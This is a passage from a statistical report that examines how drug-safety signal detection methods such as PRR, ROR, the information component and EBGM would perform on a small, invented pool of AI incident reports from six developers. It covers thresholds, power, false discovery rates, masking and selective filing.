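| ROR | 7.0 | 1.4 | Yes |
| O/E without shrinkage | 2.5 | 0.81 | No |
| IC, converted to a ratio | 2.2 | 0.76 | No |
| IC with only the other developers as comparator (E = 1) | 3.7 | 1.27 | Yes |

The choice of comparator affects this result more than shrinkage does. Shrinkage is the best-known difference between the measures, but it only lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 2.2, and the pair would not be flagged even without it. If the analyst leaves A out of its own comparator, the expected count falls from 2 to 1, and the same five reports are enough to flag the pair.

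The last row isn't necessarily the right answer, because the IC's formula treats the expected count as an exact number. In a drug database the expected count is nearly exact because thousands of reports determine it, but here an expected count of 1 comes from three reports filed by five companies. With four reports, the expected count would have been 1.33 and the IC's lower limit would have dropped to 1.04. The PRR and ROR have such wide intervals because they include this uncertainty.

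The Poisson model also overstates the probability of a high count arising by chance in so small a table. It sets no upper limit on the count, and with a mean of 2 it gives a 5.3% chance of five or more reports. In the pool of 60 reports, 15 are about A and only eight concern unauthorised access. Fisher's exact test holds both totals fixed and counts every possibility. There are about 2.56 billion ways to choose which eight of the 60 reports concern unauthorised access, and about 48 million of them give A five or more, a probability of 1.9%.

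The discrepancy can be large. Suppose A had filed all four reports of some event. If developer and event were unrelated, this would happen about three times in a thousand, yet the IC025 would be about −0.15, so the pair would not be flagged. In a table this small, an IC025 below zero is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

The confidence intervals for the PRR and ROR assume that the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when cells contain three and five reports. Fisher's test doesn't make this assumption, so it is the best check on a single pair in a table of 60 reports. Its p-value of 0.019 applies to one pair chosen in advance, but a screen of this table would test 48 pairs.

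### The EBGM and its prior

The US Food and Drug Administration has favoured a fourth measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). DuMouchel published the underlying method, the Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, in 1999. It uses the same Poisson model as the IC. The IC's prior is the same for every database, but the analyst estimates the EBGM's prior from all the cells in the table, which is what "empirical Bayes" means.

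The method assumes that the true ratios come from a mixture of two gamma distributions. In a typical drug database, one covers the many pairs with ratios near 1 and the other covers the few with high ratios. The mixture has five unknown parameters: the shape and rate of each distribution, and the share of pairs that belong to the first. The calculation has four steps.

1. Work out O and E for every cell, including the empty ones.
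2. Find the five parameters that make the whole set of counts most probable. A computer does this by trial and improvement, since no formula gives the answer.
3. Update the prior for each pair. Both gamma distributions gain O in their shape and E in their rate, as with the IC, and the one that better predicted the pair's count gains weight.
4. Take the geometric mean of the resulting distribution, which is the exponential of the average of ln λ. This is the EBGM. The distribution's 5% point is EB05.

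Cutroneo and colleagues give the customary threshold as an EB05 of at least 2, but companies vary it. Park, Jung and colleagues (2020) report in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* that AstraZeneca used 1.8 and GlaxoSmithKline used 2.

Learning the prior works well when the table has many cells. Park and colleagues applied the method to Korean reports that formed a table of 1,484 reactions by 1,716 drugs, or about 2.5 million cells. Even if only one pair in a thousand had a raised ratio, about 2,500 cells would help to determine the distribution of raised ratios. The invented pool has only 48 cells. Perhaps one or two of them reflect a real excess, and those would have to determine a whole gamma distribution. A's own pair might well be one of them, and its count would then be judged against a prior estimated largely from that same count.

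Only 35 of the 48 counts can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. In a small table like this one, the counts therefore vary less around their expected values than the Poisson model predicts. A common measure of this variation is the sum of (O − E)²/E over all the cells. If the true ratios were all 1, this sum would average 48 under the Poisson model but only about 36 in a table with these fixed totals. As a result, fitting the prior could treat real differences between developers as noise and put every ratio, and therefore every EBGM, close to 1.

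A's pair shows how much depends on the prior:

| Prior for the true ratios | EBGM for A's pair |
|---|---|
| One gamma distribution, shape and rate 20 (95% of ratios between 0.6 and 1.5) | 1.1 |
| The two-gamma mixture from which the fitting usually starts | 1.6 |
| One gamma distribution, shape and rate 0.5 (the IC's prior) | 2.0 |

The middle row uses starting values listed by Dame and colleagues, which put a third of the pairs in a widely spread distribution with mean 2 and the rest in a narrower one with mean 0.5. None of the three priors is unreasonable for AI developers, and 60 reports could hardly rule any of them out. The pair fails the EB05 threshold under all three, but its estimated excess ranges from 10% to 100% depending on the prior, so a regulator could not defend the estimate to the company concerned.

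Park and colleagues likewise say that analysts usually avoid the method on small datasets, because the estimates of its prior are unstable. They describe a simpler alternative with a single gamma distribution whose two parameters the analyst fixes in advance. Setting both to 0.5 gives the same prior as the IC.

### Different formulas under the same names

Formulas with the same name in the drug literature can give quite different results. Tan and colleagues and Park and colleagues both give the PRR in the other direction, as A's share of the unauthorised-access reports divided by A's share of all other reports. For the invented table this is (5/8) / (10/52), or 3.25 instead of 5.0. The ROR is the same in both directions, but the formula for its interval in Tan and colleagues' review has minus signs where there should be plus signs, and on this table it would require the square root of a negative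 number.

The name IC covers at least three estimates. Cutroneo and colleagues define it as the plain logarithm of O/E, which is 1.32 here. The 1998 version, which Tan and colleagues describe, assumes binomial counts and gives about 0.9. The version that adds one half to both O and E gives 1.14. The lower limits differ even more. *Metformin-associated diarrhea in FAERS*, a study of a diabetes drug, uses the plain logarithm with a conventional standard error and warns that its lower limit is not the Bayesian IC025. On the invented table that limit is +0.87 and IC025 is −0.42, so confusing the two would reverse the conclusion.

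*Safety assessment of laronidase*, a study of an enzyme treatment, gives the formula for the EBGM as O/E, with no prior and no shrinkage. That formula would give 2.5 for A's pair. Published code is safer than a formula copied from a paper, but the analyst should still run it on a small table with known answers, such as the one above.

### Likelihood ratio tests and newer Bayesian models

None of the thresholds so far accounts for the number of event types that the analyst examines. Likelihood ratio tests do. Huang and colleagues introduced them to drug screening in 2011. For each event type, the analyst calculates how much more probable A's reports are if A has its own rate for that event than if it shares the common rate. With n for A's total, the ratio of the two probabilities is

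LR = (O/E)^O × ((n − O) / (n − E))^(n − O) = 2.5⁵ × (10/13)¹⁰ = 7.1

The analyst keeps the largest ratio across all the event types. To simulate chance, a computer then assigns A's 15 reports to event types at random, with probabilities proportional to the event totals. It repeats this thousands of times and records the largest ratio each time. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the largest ratio is at least as large as the observed one.

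The result depends on the other seven columns. If each held seven or eight reports, about a quarter of random tables would have a ratio of 7.1 or more in A's favour for at least one event type, so the p-value would be about 0.25. A's excess of unauthorised access looks much less remarkable once the analyst allows for the seven other event types that might have shown an excess instead. This corrects only for the event types within A's row. Zhao and colleagues extended the test to several drugs at once, which here would mean all six developers.

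Newer Bayesian models mostly try to make the prior more flexible. Tan and colleagues describe some that replace the EBGM's two gamma distributions with a larger number determined by the data, and others that drop the gamma shape. In their simulations, such models estimated the size of ratios better than the older Bayesian ones and were about as good at detecting which pairs had a raised ratio. Tan and colleagues also recommend checking for structural zeros before using the EBGM. These are cells that must be empty, such as an injection-site reaction to a tablet. A table of AI incidents would have them too, since a company that offers no coding agent cannot have incidents with one.

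Other models share information between rows or columns. Huang and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection*, let each drug have its own pattern of reactions while using data from related drugs. Across 1,491 reactions, the counts for six cholesterol-lowering statins had pairwise correlations of about 0.4 to 0.68, so the drugs were related but not interchangeable. In simulations with many weak signals among rare reactions and new drugs, their model often found at least twice as many true signals as existing methods. Dame and colleagues instead share information between related reactions, using the medical dictionary's groups, and report better detection than the Gamma-Poisson Shrinker.

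The idea is attractive because frontier models from different companies may resemble one another as much as statins do. But the statin model estimated the similarities between drugs from more than a thousand reactions, and an AI table with eight event types has very little data for estimating the similarities between AI models. The analyst would have to make assumptions about whatever the data could not show.

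### How the measures perform on drug data

*Hypersensitivity reactions to anticancer agents* reports that as of 2011 the British drug regulator used the PRR, the Dutch centre the ROR, the WHO the IC and the US Food and Drug Administration the EBGM. Later comparisons suggest that the choice of threshold matters at least as much as the choice of measure.

Park and colleagues tested the measures on simulated data, so they knew which drug-reaction pairs were real signals. Each dataset covered 500 drugs and 300 reactions, with a total of 300,000 to a million reports, and they generated 1,000 datasets for each setting. Between 3% and 10% of the pairs were real signals, with true ratios drawn from 1.2 to 10 in one set of runs and from 1.2 to 4 in another. The table shows their results for 300,000 reports and 3% real signals. The last column comes from separate runs with no real signals and gives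 the chance of at least one false flag for a given drug.

| Rule | Signals found, ratios to 10 | Flags that were real | Signals found, ratios to 4 | Flags that were real | Any false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROR or PRR, lower limit above 1 | 75% | 25% | 52% | 16% | 100% |
| Shrunk O/E with the IC's prior, lower limit above 1 | 49% | 87% | 17% | 86% | 74% |
| Likelihood ratio test, p below 0.05 | 41% | 99% | 10% | 94% | 7% |
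| EB05 above 1 | 42% | over 99% | 8% | 98% | 57% |
| EB05 above 2 | 41% | over 99% | 0.5% | 100% | 0% |

The ROR and PRR detect the most signals, but three-quarters or more of the follow-up work goes to false ones. With the customary American EB05 threshold, almost every flag is real, but the analyst misses nearly all signals with ratios below 4. This matters for AI because A's O/E could never exceed 4. A regulator that adopted this threshold because it raises few false flags would probably find nothing.

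The simulation is somewhat unfair to the ROR and PRR because Park and colleagues did not impose the usual minimum of three reports, which they suggest may be sensible. Their analysis of Korean reports from 2012 to 2016 includes a case that this minimum would have removed. Two reports linked the diabetes drug voglibose to low blood sodium, where 0.18 were expected. Both the ROR and the PRR flagged the pair, even with a stricter threshold of 2 for the lower confidence limit, while the EB05 was only 0.49.

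Across the whole Korean database, the ROR and PRR each flagged 48,102 of about 2.6 million pairs. The likelihood ratio test flagged 10,562, the EBGM 7,489, and shrinkage with a single gamma prior 5,560. Nobody knows how many of these associations were real, so the counts show how much work each rule would create for reviewers but provide little evidence of its accuracy.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) draws on a comparison that used real reports and had known adverse reactions for 220 products as reference answers. The reports came from seven databases (four company, one national and two international). The researchers built 15 flagging rules from five measures and recalculated the flags month by month. No measure did best everywhere, and with suitable thresholds the different measures achieved about the same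 balance between finding reactions and avoiding false flags, so an agency could choose whichever was easiest to run and explain.

Differences in thresholds explain most of the apparent contradiction between this result and the large gaps in the simulation. Park and colleagues applied similar cut-offs to every measure, but these are much stricter for some measures than for others. The European comparison tested how well each measure could perform with rules suited to it. The guideline therefore advises agencies to reduce false flags by raising the minimum number of reports rather than the required ratio. A lower limit set above 1 could exclude reactions that a drug causes but makes only modestly more likely.

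Good thresholds depend on the database, which makes them hard for an AI regulator to choose. The European Medicines Agency tells organisations to measure performance on the data they will screen, which requires a list of associations already known to be real. No such list exists for AI developers and types of incident. The nearest substitute is simulation, which Park and colleagues used on a much larger scale. A regulator could simulate thousands of tables with six developers, eight event types and 60 reports, build in an excess of known size, and count how often each rule detects it.

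## What a few dozen reports can and cannot show

With only a few dozen reports, chance can produce a flag where nothing is wrong or hide a real excess. Drug researchers have measured these false flags and used the results to recommend a minimum database size. They offer less guidance on missed excesses, but an analyst can calculate which ones a small database is likely to miss.

### Minimum sizes for drug databases

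*Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) examined how small a database can be before too many of its flags are spurious. Caster and colleagues divided VigiBase, the WHO's global database, into three kinds of subset. The random subsets came in 11 fixed sizes, from 250 to 100,000 reports, with 500 draws at each size. The country subsets each held the reports from one of 131 countries. The remaining subsets followed the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification, a standard way of grouping drugs.

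In each subset they counted the drug-reaction pairs flagged by an IC025 above zero. They then shuffled the data to remove any true connection between drugs and reactions, and counted the flags again. Any flag in the shuffled data is spurious. The spuriousness rate is the number of flags in the shuffled data divided by the number in the real data, so a subset with 200 real flags and 20 after shuffling has a rate of 0.10.

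Caster and colleagues left out any subset with fewer than five flags in the real data, which removed 21 countries, all with fewer than 500 reports. In the other 110 countries, the rate stayed below 0.15 regardless of size, and only seven countries exceeded 0.10, the level found in large subsets. In random subsets, the upper end of the rates came close to 0.10 only once the subsets had about 3,000 to 5,000 reports. They therefore recommend at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for any other database or subset.

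They also checked the flags from three countries' databases when each held fewer than 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000 reports. Between 87% and 100% of the flagged pairs were already on the drug's label or otherwise known. This is good evidence that the flags were mostly genuine, but flags for known reactions are less useful to an agency looking for new ones.

The study did not measure sensitivity, the share of real associations that screening flags, and Caster and colleagues expect it to be poor in small databases. Screening a database that meets the minimum can therefore still miss most real associations. In their 2024 guidance, Cutroneo and colleagues keep the figure of 500 as the lower bound of a "small" database and warn that screening produces false positives at any size.

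It isn't obvious which minimum suits a pool of AI filings. A file that one office collects under one law resembles a national database, although California's portal takes reports from both companies and the public, and Sidhu and colleagues describe incidents coming to light in different ways, including a provider's automated monitoring, bug reports, the police and the news. An analyst who extracts the frontier incidents from a public catalogue has something closer to a subset of a larger database, for which the minimum is 5,000. The invented pool of 60 reports is too small by either standard. It is about an eighth of the smaller minimum, and the smallest random subset in the study was four times its size.

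Neither minimum transfers directly, however, because the tables have different shapes. A drug database of 500 reports may cover hundreds of drugs and hundreds of reactions, so nearly all its cells are empty. The invented pool has only 48 cells and averages 1.25 reports in each. Its rate of spurious flags could be higher or lower than that of a 500-report drug database, and the analyst can measure it by shuffling the pool.

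### How often a real excess would raise a flag

Power is the probability that a test flags an excess that really exists. For developer A and unauthorised access, the expected count is 2. Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least t reports when the average is m is

P(at least t) = 1 − (the sum of e^(−m) × m^k / k! for k from 0 to t − 1)

When m is 2, five or more reports occur by chance 5.3% of the time and six or more 1.7% of the time. An analyst who will accept a false flag at most 5% of the time must therefore set the threshold at six reports. If A's true rate is three times the expected one, its count averages 6 and has a 55% chance of reaching the threshold, so the test would miss this serious increase almost half the time.

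A screen of all 48 pairs, each with a 1.7% chance of a false flag, would raise 0.8 false flags on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 48 gives a limit of 0.104% per test. Eight or more reports occur by chance 0.110% of the time, slightly above this limit, so the threshold rises to nine. The chance of detecting a true tripling then falls to 15%.

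The table below repeats the calculation for larger pools in which A and unauthorised access keep the same shares of the reports.

| Reports in pool | Expected count | Threshold for one pair | Tripling found | Threshold for 48 pairs | Tripling found | Doubling found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 6 | 55% | 9 | 15% | 2% |
| 150 | 5 | 10 | 93% | 14 | 64% | 14% |
| 300 | 10 | 16 | over 99% | 22 | 95% | 36% |

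Three hundred reports would be enough to screen for a tripling but not a doubling. A regulator that waited years to collect them would mix reports on models with very different failure rates, as the changes in ChatGPT during 2025 showed.

Even these figures are too optimistic for the pool of 60. Only eight of its reports concern unauthorised access, so A could not have filed nine of them. And if unauthorised access were three times as common in A's reports as in other developers' reports, A would account for about four of the eight, not six.

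Holding the totals fixed, as Fisher's exact test does, gives more realistic results. In the table below, "odds tripled" means a true reporting odds ratio of 3.

| Reports from A, out of 8 | Chance if unrelated | Chance if odds tripled | Chance if odds ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 9.8% | 55% | 96% |
| 5 or more | 1.9% | 26% | 83% |
| 6 or more | 0.21% | 7.6% | 55% |
| 7 or more | 0.012% | 1.2% | 23% |

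For a result to be significant at the 5% level, A must account for at least five of the eight reports, and the test detects tripled odds about a quarter of the time. After the Bonferroni correction, A must account for at least seven, and the test would almost never detect tripled odds and would miss even a tenfold difference three times out of four.

### False discovery rates

The Bonferroni correction, used in some drug studies, limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false flag in the table. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a search for drugs linked to a form of muscle breakdown, required a Bonferroni-adjusted p-value below 0.01 from Fisher's test, an ROR interval above 1, and more than 100 reports of the reaction for each drug. A strict correction is workable in a study that size, since its minimum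 for a single pair exceeds the whole invented pool.

Heller and Gur (2011), in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests*, argue that drug screening needs a more lenient standard because experts investigate every flag, so a few false ones do little harm as long as they remain a small fraction of the total. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags. Ordinary PRR and ROR screening does not control this rate because, as Tan and colleagues point out, these measures treat each pair separately.

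The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/48, the second with 2 × 0.05/48, and so on. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, and flags that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value.

The procedure's limits loosen as flags accumulate, so it helps most when a table contains many real associations, and it can help a great deal in a drug database. The invented pool might contain only one real excess, and a lone flag has to meet the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/48 even under this procedure. If the table contains no real excess, every flag is false, and the false discovery rate equals the chance of raising any flag.

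### Why exact tests undershoot the chosen error rate

An analyst who wants to keep the error rate for A's pair below 5% has to accept a rate of 1.9%, because report counts are whole numbers. A threshold of four reports gives a 9.8% chance of a false flag, and a threshold of five gives 1.9%. The shortfall is proportionally larger after the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the permitted rate to 0.104%. Six reports give 0.21%, so the analyst has to use seven, which gives 0.012%, about a ninth of the permitted rate.

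Testing more pairs does not solve this, as Heller and Gur emphasise, because every test's actual error rate falls below its target. One of their simulations compared two groups of 25 people on 20 possible outcomes, only one of which truly differed, at 10% in one group and 30% in the other. With a target false discovery rate of 5%, the standard procedure had an actual rate of 0.1% and detected the real difference only 9% of the time. Heyse's 2011 version, which accounts for the gaps between possible p-values, detected it 25% of the time, with a false discovery rate of 3.6%. With 200 people in each group, both versions detected it about 99% of the time.

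Heyse's version counts only the false flags that could occur. Suppose an event type in the invented pool has three reports, all filed by a developer with nine reports in total. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0025, the lowest possible for this pair. Because the pair can never reach the Bonferroni limit, there is no reason to tighten the threshold for every other pair to account for it.

A simpler adjustment is the mid-P value, the average of the observed p-value and the next smaller one that could have occurred. For six of A's eight reports it is 0.108%, just above the Bonferroni limit. Mid-P values can push the error above the chosen rate, and Heller and Gur constructed an example in which Heyse's version exceeds its 5% limit very slightly.

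The gains on real reports are modest. Heller and Gur searched for drugs linked to amnesia in 686,911 British reports, 2,051 of which mentioned amnesia. The standard procedure found 23 drugs, using mid-P values raised the count to 25, and Heyse's version found 27. One of the additions was bupropion, an antidepressant that French researchers had separately linked to memory disorders. *Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests* (2017) reanalysed the data and found 27 drugs with newer procedures and 24 with the standard one. *DiscreteFDR* (2019) provides free software for such procedures, with the amnesia data as an example.

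### Shuffling the event labels

An analyst can avoid most of this theory by applying the method Caster and colleagues used on VigiBase to the actual pool. The method requires only the list of reports and a short script.

1. Make a list with one line per report, giving the developer and the event type.
2. Apply the flagging rule from the written plan and count the flags.
3. Shuffle the event column and leave the developer column alone. Each developer keeps its number of reports and each event type keeps its total, so the expected counts stay the same, but any link between developer and event is now accidental.
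4. Build the new table, apply the same rule and count the flags again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times.
6. Record the average number of flags per shuffled table and the share of shuffled tables with at least as many flags as the real one.

For the invented pool, suppose each of the five developers other than A filed nine reports, four event types have eight reports each, and four others have seven each. With enough shuffles, the averages approach the exact values given by Fisher's formula.

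| Flagging rule | Reports A needs, out of 8 | Average false flags per shuffled table |
|---|---|---|
| ROR, at least three reports and interval above 1 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Fisher's test, p at most 0.05 | 5 | 0.52 |
| IC025 above zero (exact calculation) | 6 | 0.04 |
| Fisher's test, p at most 0.05/48 | 7 | 0.01 |

The ROR rule raises one or two flags in this pool even when developer and event are unrelated, so a regulator that found two would have about as many as chance produces. Most of these chance flags fall on the smaller developers. For example, if a developer with nine reports filed three of the seven reports of some event, the ROR is 5.9 and the lower end of its interval is 1.05, just high enough for a flag.

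A's five reports had a p-value of 0.019, but a shuffled table contains on average 0.52 pairs with a p-value that small, so finding one somewhere in the table is unremarkable. The Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.019 by 48 to get 0.90, which overstates how often chance produces such a pair. If A had filed six reports, the average would be 0.04, low enough to flag the pair at the 5% level, although Bonferroni would still not flag it. The shuffles automatically account for the gaps between possible counts, which lowers A's threshold from seven reports to six and raises the chance of detecting a tenfold difference from 23% to 55%.

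The likelihood ratio p-value for A's row was about 0.25 when the simulation fixed only A's total. It is at most 0.11 when shuffling also fixes the event totals.

Caster and colleagues' ratio is less useful here than the plain average because a pool of 60 reports might have only one or two real flags. With so small a denominator, the ratio doubles or halves when one report changes. They excluded subsets with fewer than five flags, so they would probably have excluded this pool.

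A shuffle also assumes that the reports are independent. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) describe 886 reports that linked the cancer drug docetaxel to anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, where 101 were expected. Of the 886, 95% listed the same seven complaints, probably because they came from a single court case. When they removed every report with that combination, 67 remained where 97 were expected. Shuffling the original file would have scattered those reports among other drugs, and chance would have seemed unable to explain the excess. If several AI reports come from one campaign or lawsuit, the analyst should merge them before shuffling or move them as a block in each shuffle.

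An ordinary shuffle also doesn't remove differences in who reports or who is at risk. Fusaroli and colleagues found 36 reports of growth retardation after polio vaccination where 11 were expected, but young children are both the people who get the vaccine and the people in whom doctors notice poor growth. Among children from 28 days to two years old, there were 34 reports where 31 were expected. An analyst can allow for this kind of difference by shuffling only within groups, such as company filings and reports by the public. With 60 reports, though, the analyst can use at most about two or three groups, because a group with a handful of reports has little to shuffle.

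### Does shrinkage solve the problem?

Norén explains in *Potential pitfalls in disproportionality analysis* (2011) that the IC's shrinkage already protects against chance findings, and the shuffled tables support this. The IC rule raised a false flag in at most one table in 25, whereas the ROR rule averaged more than one false flag per table. Fusaroli and colleagues caution that the IC does not formally control the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, but in this pool it happened to keep the family-wise error rate below 5%.

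The IC rule requires six of the eight reports to be from A, while the ROR rule requires five. Requiring the sixth report cuts the chance of a false flag from 1.9% to 0.21%, but it also cuts the chance of finding tripled odds from 26% to 7.6%. An agency using the IC on this pool would therefore miss more than nine out of ten developers with tripled odds.

No other formula avoids this trade-off using the same counts. With the totals fixed, the PRR, ROR, IC and EBGM all rise as A's count rises, so a threshold on any of them amounts to a minimum count for A. Shrinkage can set that minimum sensibly across the table by requiring relatively more evidence where the expected count is tiny, but it cannot make six reports out of eight more likely when A's odds really are tripled. Only more information can do that, from additional reports, usage figures or other jurisdictions.

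The right threshold also depends on how much work a false flag creates. An agency with tens of thousands of flagged pairs has to be strict because it can't investigate them all. A regulator with 60 reports can read every one in a few days, so it could reasonably use the lenient threshold of five, provided it also tells reviewers how many flags the shuffled tables produced.

People who read the individual reports can also find signals that no disproportionality threshold would flag. In 2009 the WHO programme's centre in Uppsala identified sensitivity to light as a signal for montelukast, an asthma drug, although the two appeared together in fewer reports than expected. Fusaroli and colleagues explain that the centre had 16 cases from eight countries, and in 15 of them the reporter suspected no other drug. The reaction cleared up in four patients after they stopped taking the drug, and it returned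 in two of those four when they took it again.

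## What changes when only a handful of developers report

More reports would solve most of the problems of a small pool, but they would not make up for having few developers. If the invented pool grew from 60 reports to 6,000 in the same proportions, chance could no longer explain developer A's excess, but every unshrunk ratio would stay the same. The analyst would still have only five other developers to compare A with. If one developer is very large, or changes what it files, the ratios of all the others change.

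### A ceiling on observed over expected

One effect of having few developers is a limit on the observed-over-expected ratio (O/E). Write T for the number of reports about a certain event and s for the developer's share of all reports in the pool. The expected count is then

E = sT

The developer cannot have filed more than all T reports of the event, so O is at most T, and

O/E ≤ T / (sT) = 1/s

The highest O/E a developer can reach depends on its share of the reports, not on the size of the pool. A developer that files a tenth of the reports can reach an O/E of 10, but one that files half can't exceed 2, even if no other company has reported the event.

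A single drug rarely accounts for enough reports for this to matter, but the US vaccine database, VAERS, became an exception during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Signaling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events*, Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues (2022) counted about 1.6 million reports up to October 2021, of which 778,681 concerned COVID-19 vaccines from just three manufacturers. Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine accounted for 53% of those, or about a quarter of the whole database, so its O/E could not exceed about 3.9 for any reaction.

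The ceiling also affects the information component (IC), a shrunk version of O/E. The third column below gives the fewest reports that can bring the IC's lower limit, IC025, above zero when every report of the event names the same developer. The last column gives the fewest needed for significance at the 5% level in Fisher's exact test, for a single pair in a pool of 60.

| Developer's share of all reports | Highest possible O/E | Fewest reports for IC025 above zero | Fewest reports for Fisher's test |
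|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 6 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 13 | 5 |

The IC column uses the common approximation. The exact calculation changes only the last figure, from 13 to 12. Fisher's test needs far fewer reports because it accounts for the fixed totals, which the IC's Poisson model ignores. Even so, it needs five reports from a developer with half the pool, because four reports would all come from that developer by chance about 6% of the time.

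An event that only one developer reports is the easiest to detect. Suppose an event makes up twice as large a share of one developer's reports as of everyone else's. The IC flags the pair after 17 reports of the event if that developer files a tenth of the pool, but only after 66 if it files half. The IC is therefore least sensitive for the largest filers, which may also be the companies with the most users. A developer with half the reports will in practice never meet the usual American threshold, an EB05 of at least 2, however many reports arrive.

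### How one developer's reports hide another's

A developer that files a large share of the reports also distorts the comparison for every other developer. In this variant of the invented pool, developer A files half of all reports, and two-thirds of A's reports concern unauthorised access.

| Invented variant | Unauthorised access | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
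| Developer B | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Other four developers | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 26 | 34 | 60 |

Four of B's ten reports concern unauthorised access, compared with 22 of the other 50. B's proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 0.40 / 0.44, or 0.9, so B looks slightly better than the rest. Without A, only two of the other 20 reports concern unauthorised access, and B's PRR is 0.40 / 0.10, or 4.0, which shows that A's reports masked B's excess.

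Norén describes the overall reporting rate as an average of the rates for the individual drugs, weighted by how many reports each drug has. A has half the reports in this pool, so its weight is one half. The developers' O/E values for any event, weighted the same way, always average 1. A's O/E is 1.54, so the other five developers must average 0.46. B's is 0.92, which is twice that average but still below 1.

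The IC flags neither company. A filed 20 of the 26 reports of unauthorised access, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if developer and event were unrelated. But because O/E is held below 2, A's exact IC025 is only −0.10. In a pool ten times larger with the same proportions, the IC would flag A, but B's PRR would still be 0.9.

Masking has delayed the detection of real drug signals. Fusaroli and colleagues give the example of the antidepressant venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, the breakdown of muscle. Cholesterol-lowering statins are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of the reports of it in the WHO database. In 2003 the database held 15 reports naming both venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, fewer than the 23 expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports of rhabdomyolysis, 14 remained and only 6 were expected, which was enough to flag the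 pair. The ordinary analysis, which kept the statin reports, did not flag it until 2010.

Masking this severe is rare in large databases. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues developed a masking ratio in *A conceptual approach to the masking effect of measures of disproportionality* to measure how far one product hides the associations of others. *Assessing the extent and impact of the masking effect* applied it to almost 50,000 drug-event pairs. About 60% of pairs in EudraVigilance, the European database, and 84% in Pfizer's database showed some masking, but only 0.003% showed important masking.

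*Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (2013) describes an algorithm that finds drug–event pairs with extreme reporting rates and repeats the analysis without them. Removing these pairs added only 3% more flags overall, but 25–50% more for critical events such as heart attack and rhabdomyolysis. It also brought detection of those events forward by one to two years.

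These studies probably understate the risk of masking for AI. According to Harpaz and colleagues, masking is more likely in smaller databases that lack diversity, for rare events and for newer products. A pool of frontier AI incidents has all of these features.

When a few products dominate the reports of one event, they can lower the reporting odds ratios (RORs) of the other products, even in a very large database. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million American reports for drugs linked to the death of bone tissue outside the jaw. They included 34 drugs with no plausible connection to it, such as antihistamines, whose RORs should have been close to 1. The median ROR of these drugs was 0.16. Removing the dominant drugs raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold. A regulator with six AI developers cannot use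 unconnected developers as a check in the same way, because it does not know whether any of them is unconnected with the event.

### When the risk rises at every developer

The weighted average of O/E is always 1, so an increase in risk across the whole industry cannot raise it. If every type of incident doubles at every developer, all the counts double, and the PRR, ROR and O/E stay the same.

If only one type of incident doubles across all developers, a developer's PRR and O/E for that type can fall. In the original invented pool, A filed five reports of unauthorised access and the other developers filed three. Suppose these become ten and six, while all other reports stay the same. A's ROR remains 7.0, but its PRR falls from 5.0 to 4.0 and its O/E from 2.5 to 2.1, because unauthorised access is now a larger share of everyone's reports. An analyst who followed only A's PRR would think that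 A had improved, even though its incidents of unauthorised access had doubled.

An industry-wide increase can also cause a misleading flag. If all the counts double, the estimates become more precise, and A's exact IC025 rises from −0.39 to 0.19. The analyst would now flag the pair, and reviewers might look for a change specific to A.

Drug agencies are less vulnerable because they can compare a whole class of drugs with thousands of others. All statins can cause rhabdomyolysis, and the association still stands out because most of the database concerns other drugs. In a pool of frontier AI incidents, every product belongs to the same class. Developers train similar models in similar ways, so their models could all develop the same new failure within a few months.

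Drug researchers create a similar situation when they compare drugs only within a class, but they can check the results against a wider pool. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compared drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one another, and one of them, methylphenidate, made up 51.3% of the comparison pool. This could have hidden methylphenidate's own signals, so the researchers repeated the analysis against all American reports about children. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, which suggested that its dominance had not caused the negative result. An AI regulator has no larger set of reports on unrelated products to use for such a check.

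### What companies choose to file

A developer that files only half of its incidents, regardless of type, will have about the same ratios as if it had filed them all, because its ratios depend on the mix of incident types in its reports. Its reports will carry less weight in the comparison group for other developers. Ratios shift much more when a developer files some types of incident more fully than others.

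Suppose that in the original pool, developer B filed nine reports, two of them about unauthorised access, and four other developers together filed 36, one of them about unauthorised access. B's reports are the same in every row of the table below.

| What developer A does | A's PRR | B's PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Files 15 reports, five about unauthorised access | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Also files 30 minor incidents of other types | 1.7 | 3.0 |
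| Instead searches its logs after a news story and files ten more reports of unauthorised access | 9.0 | 0.85 |

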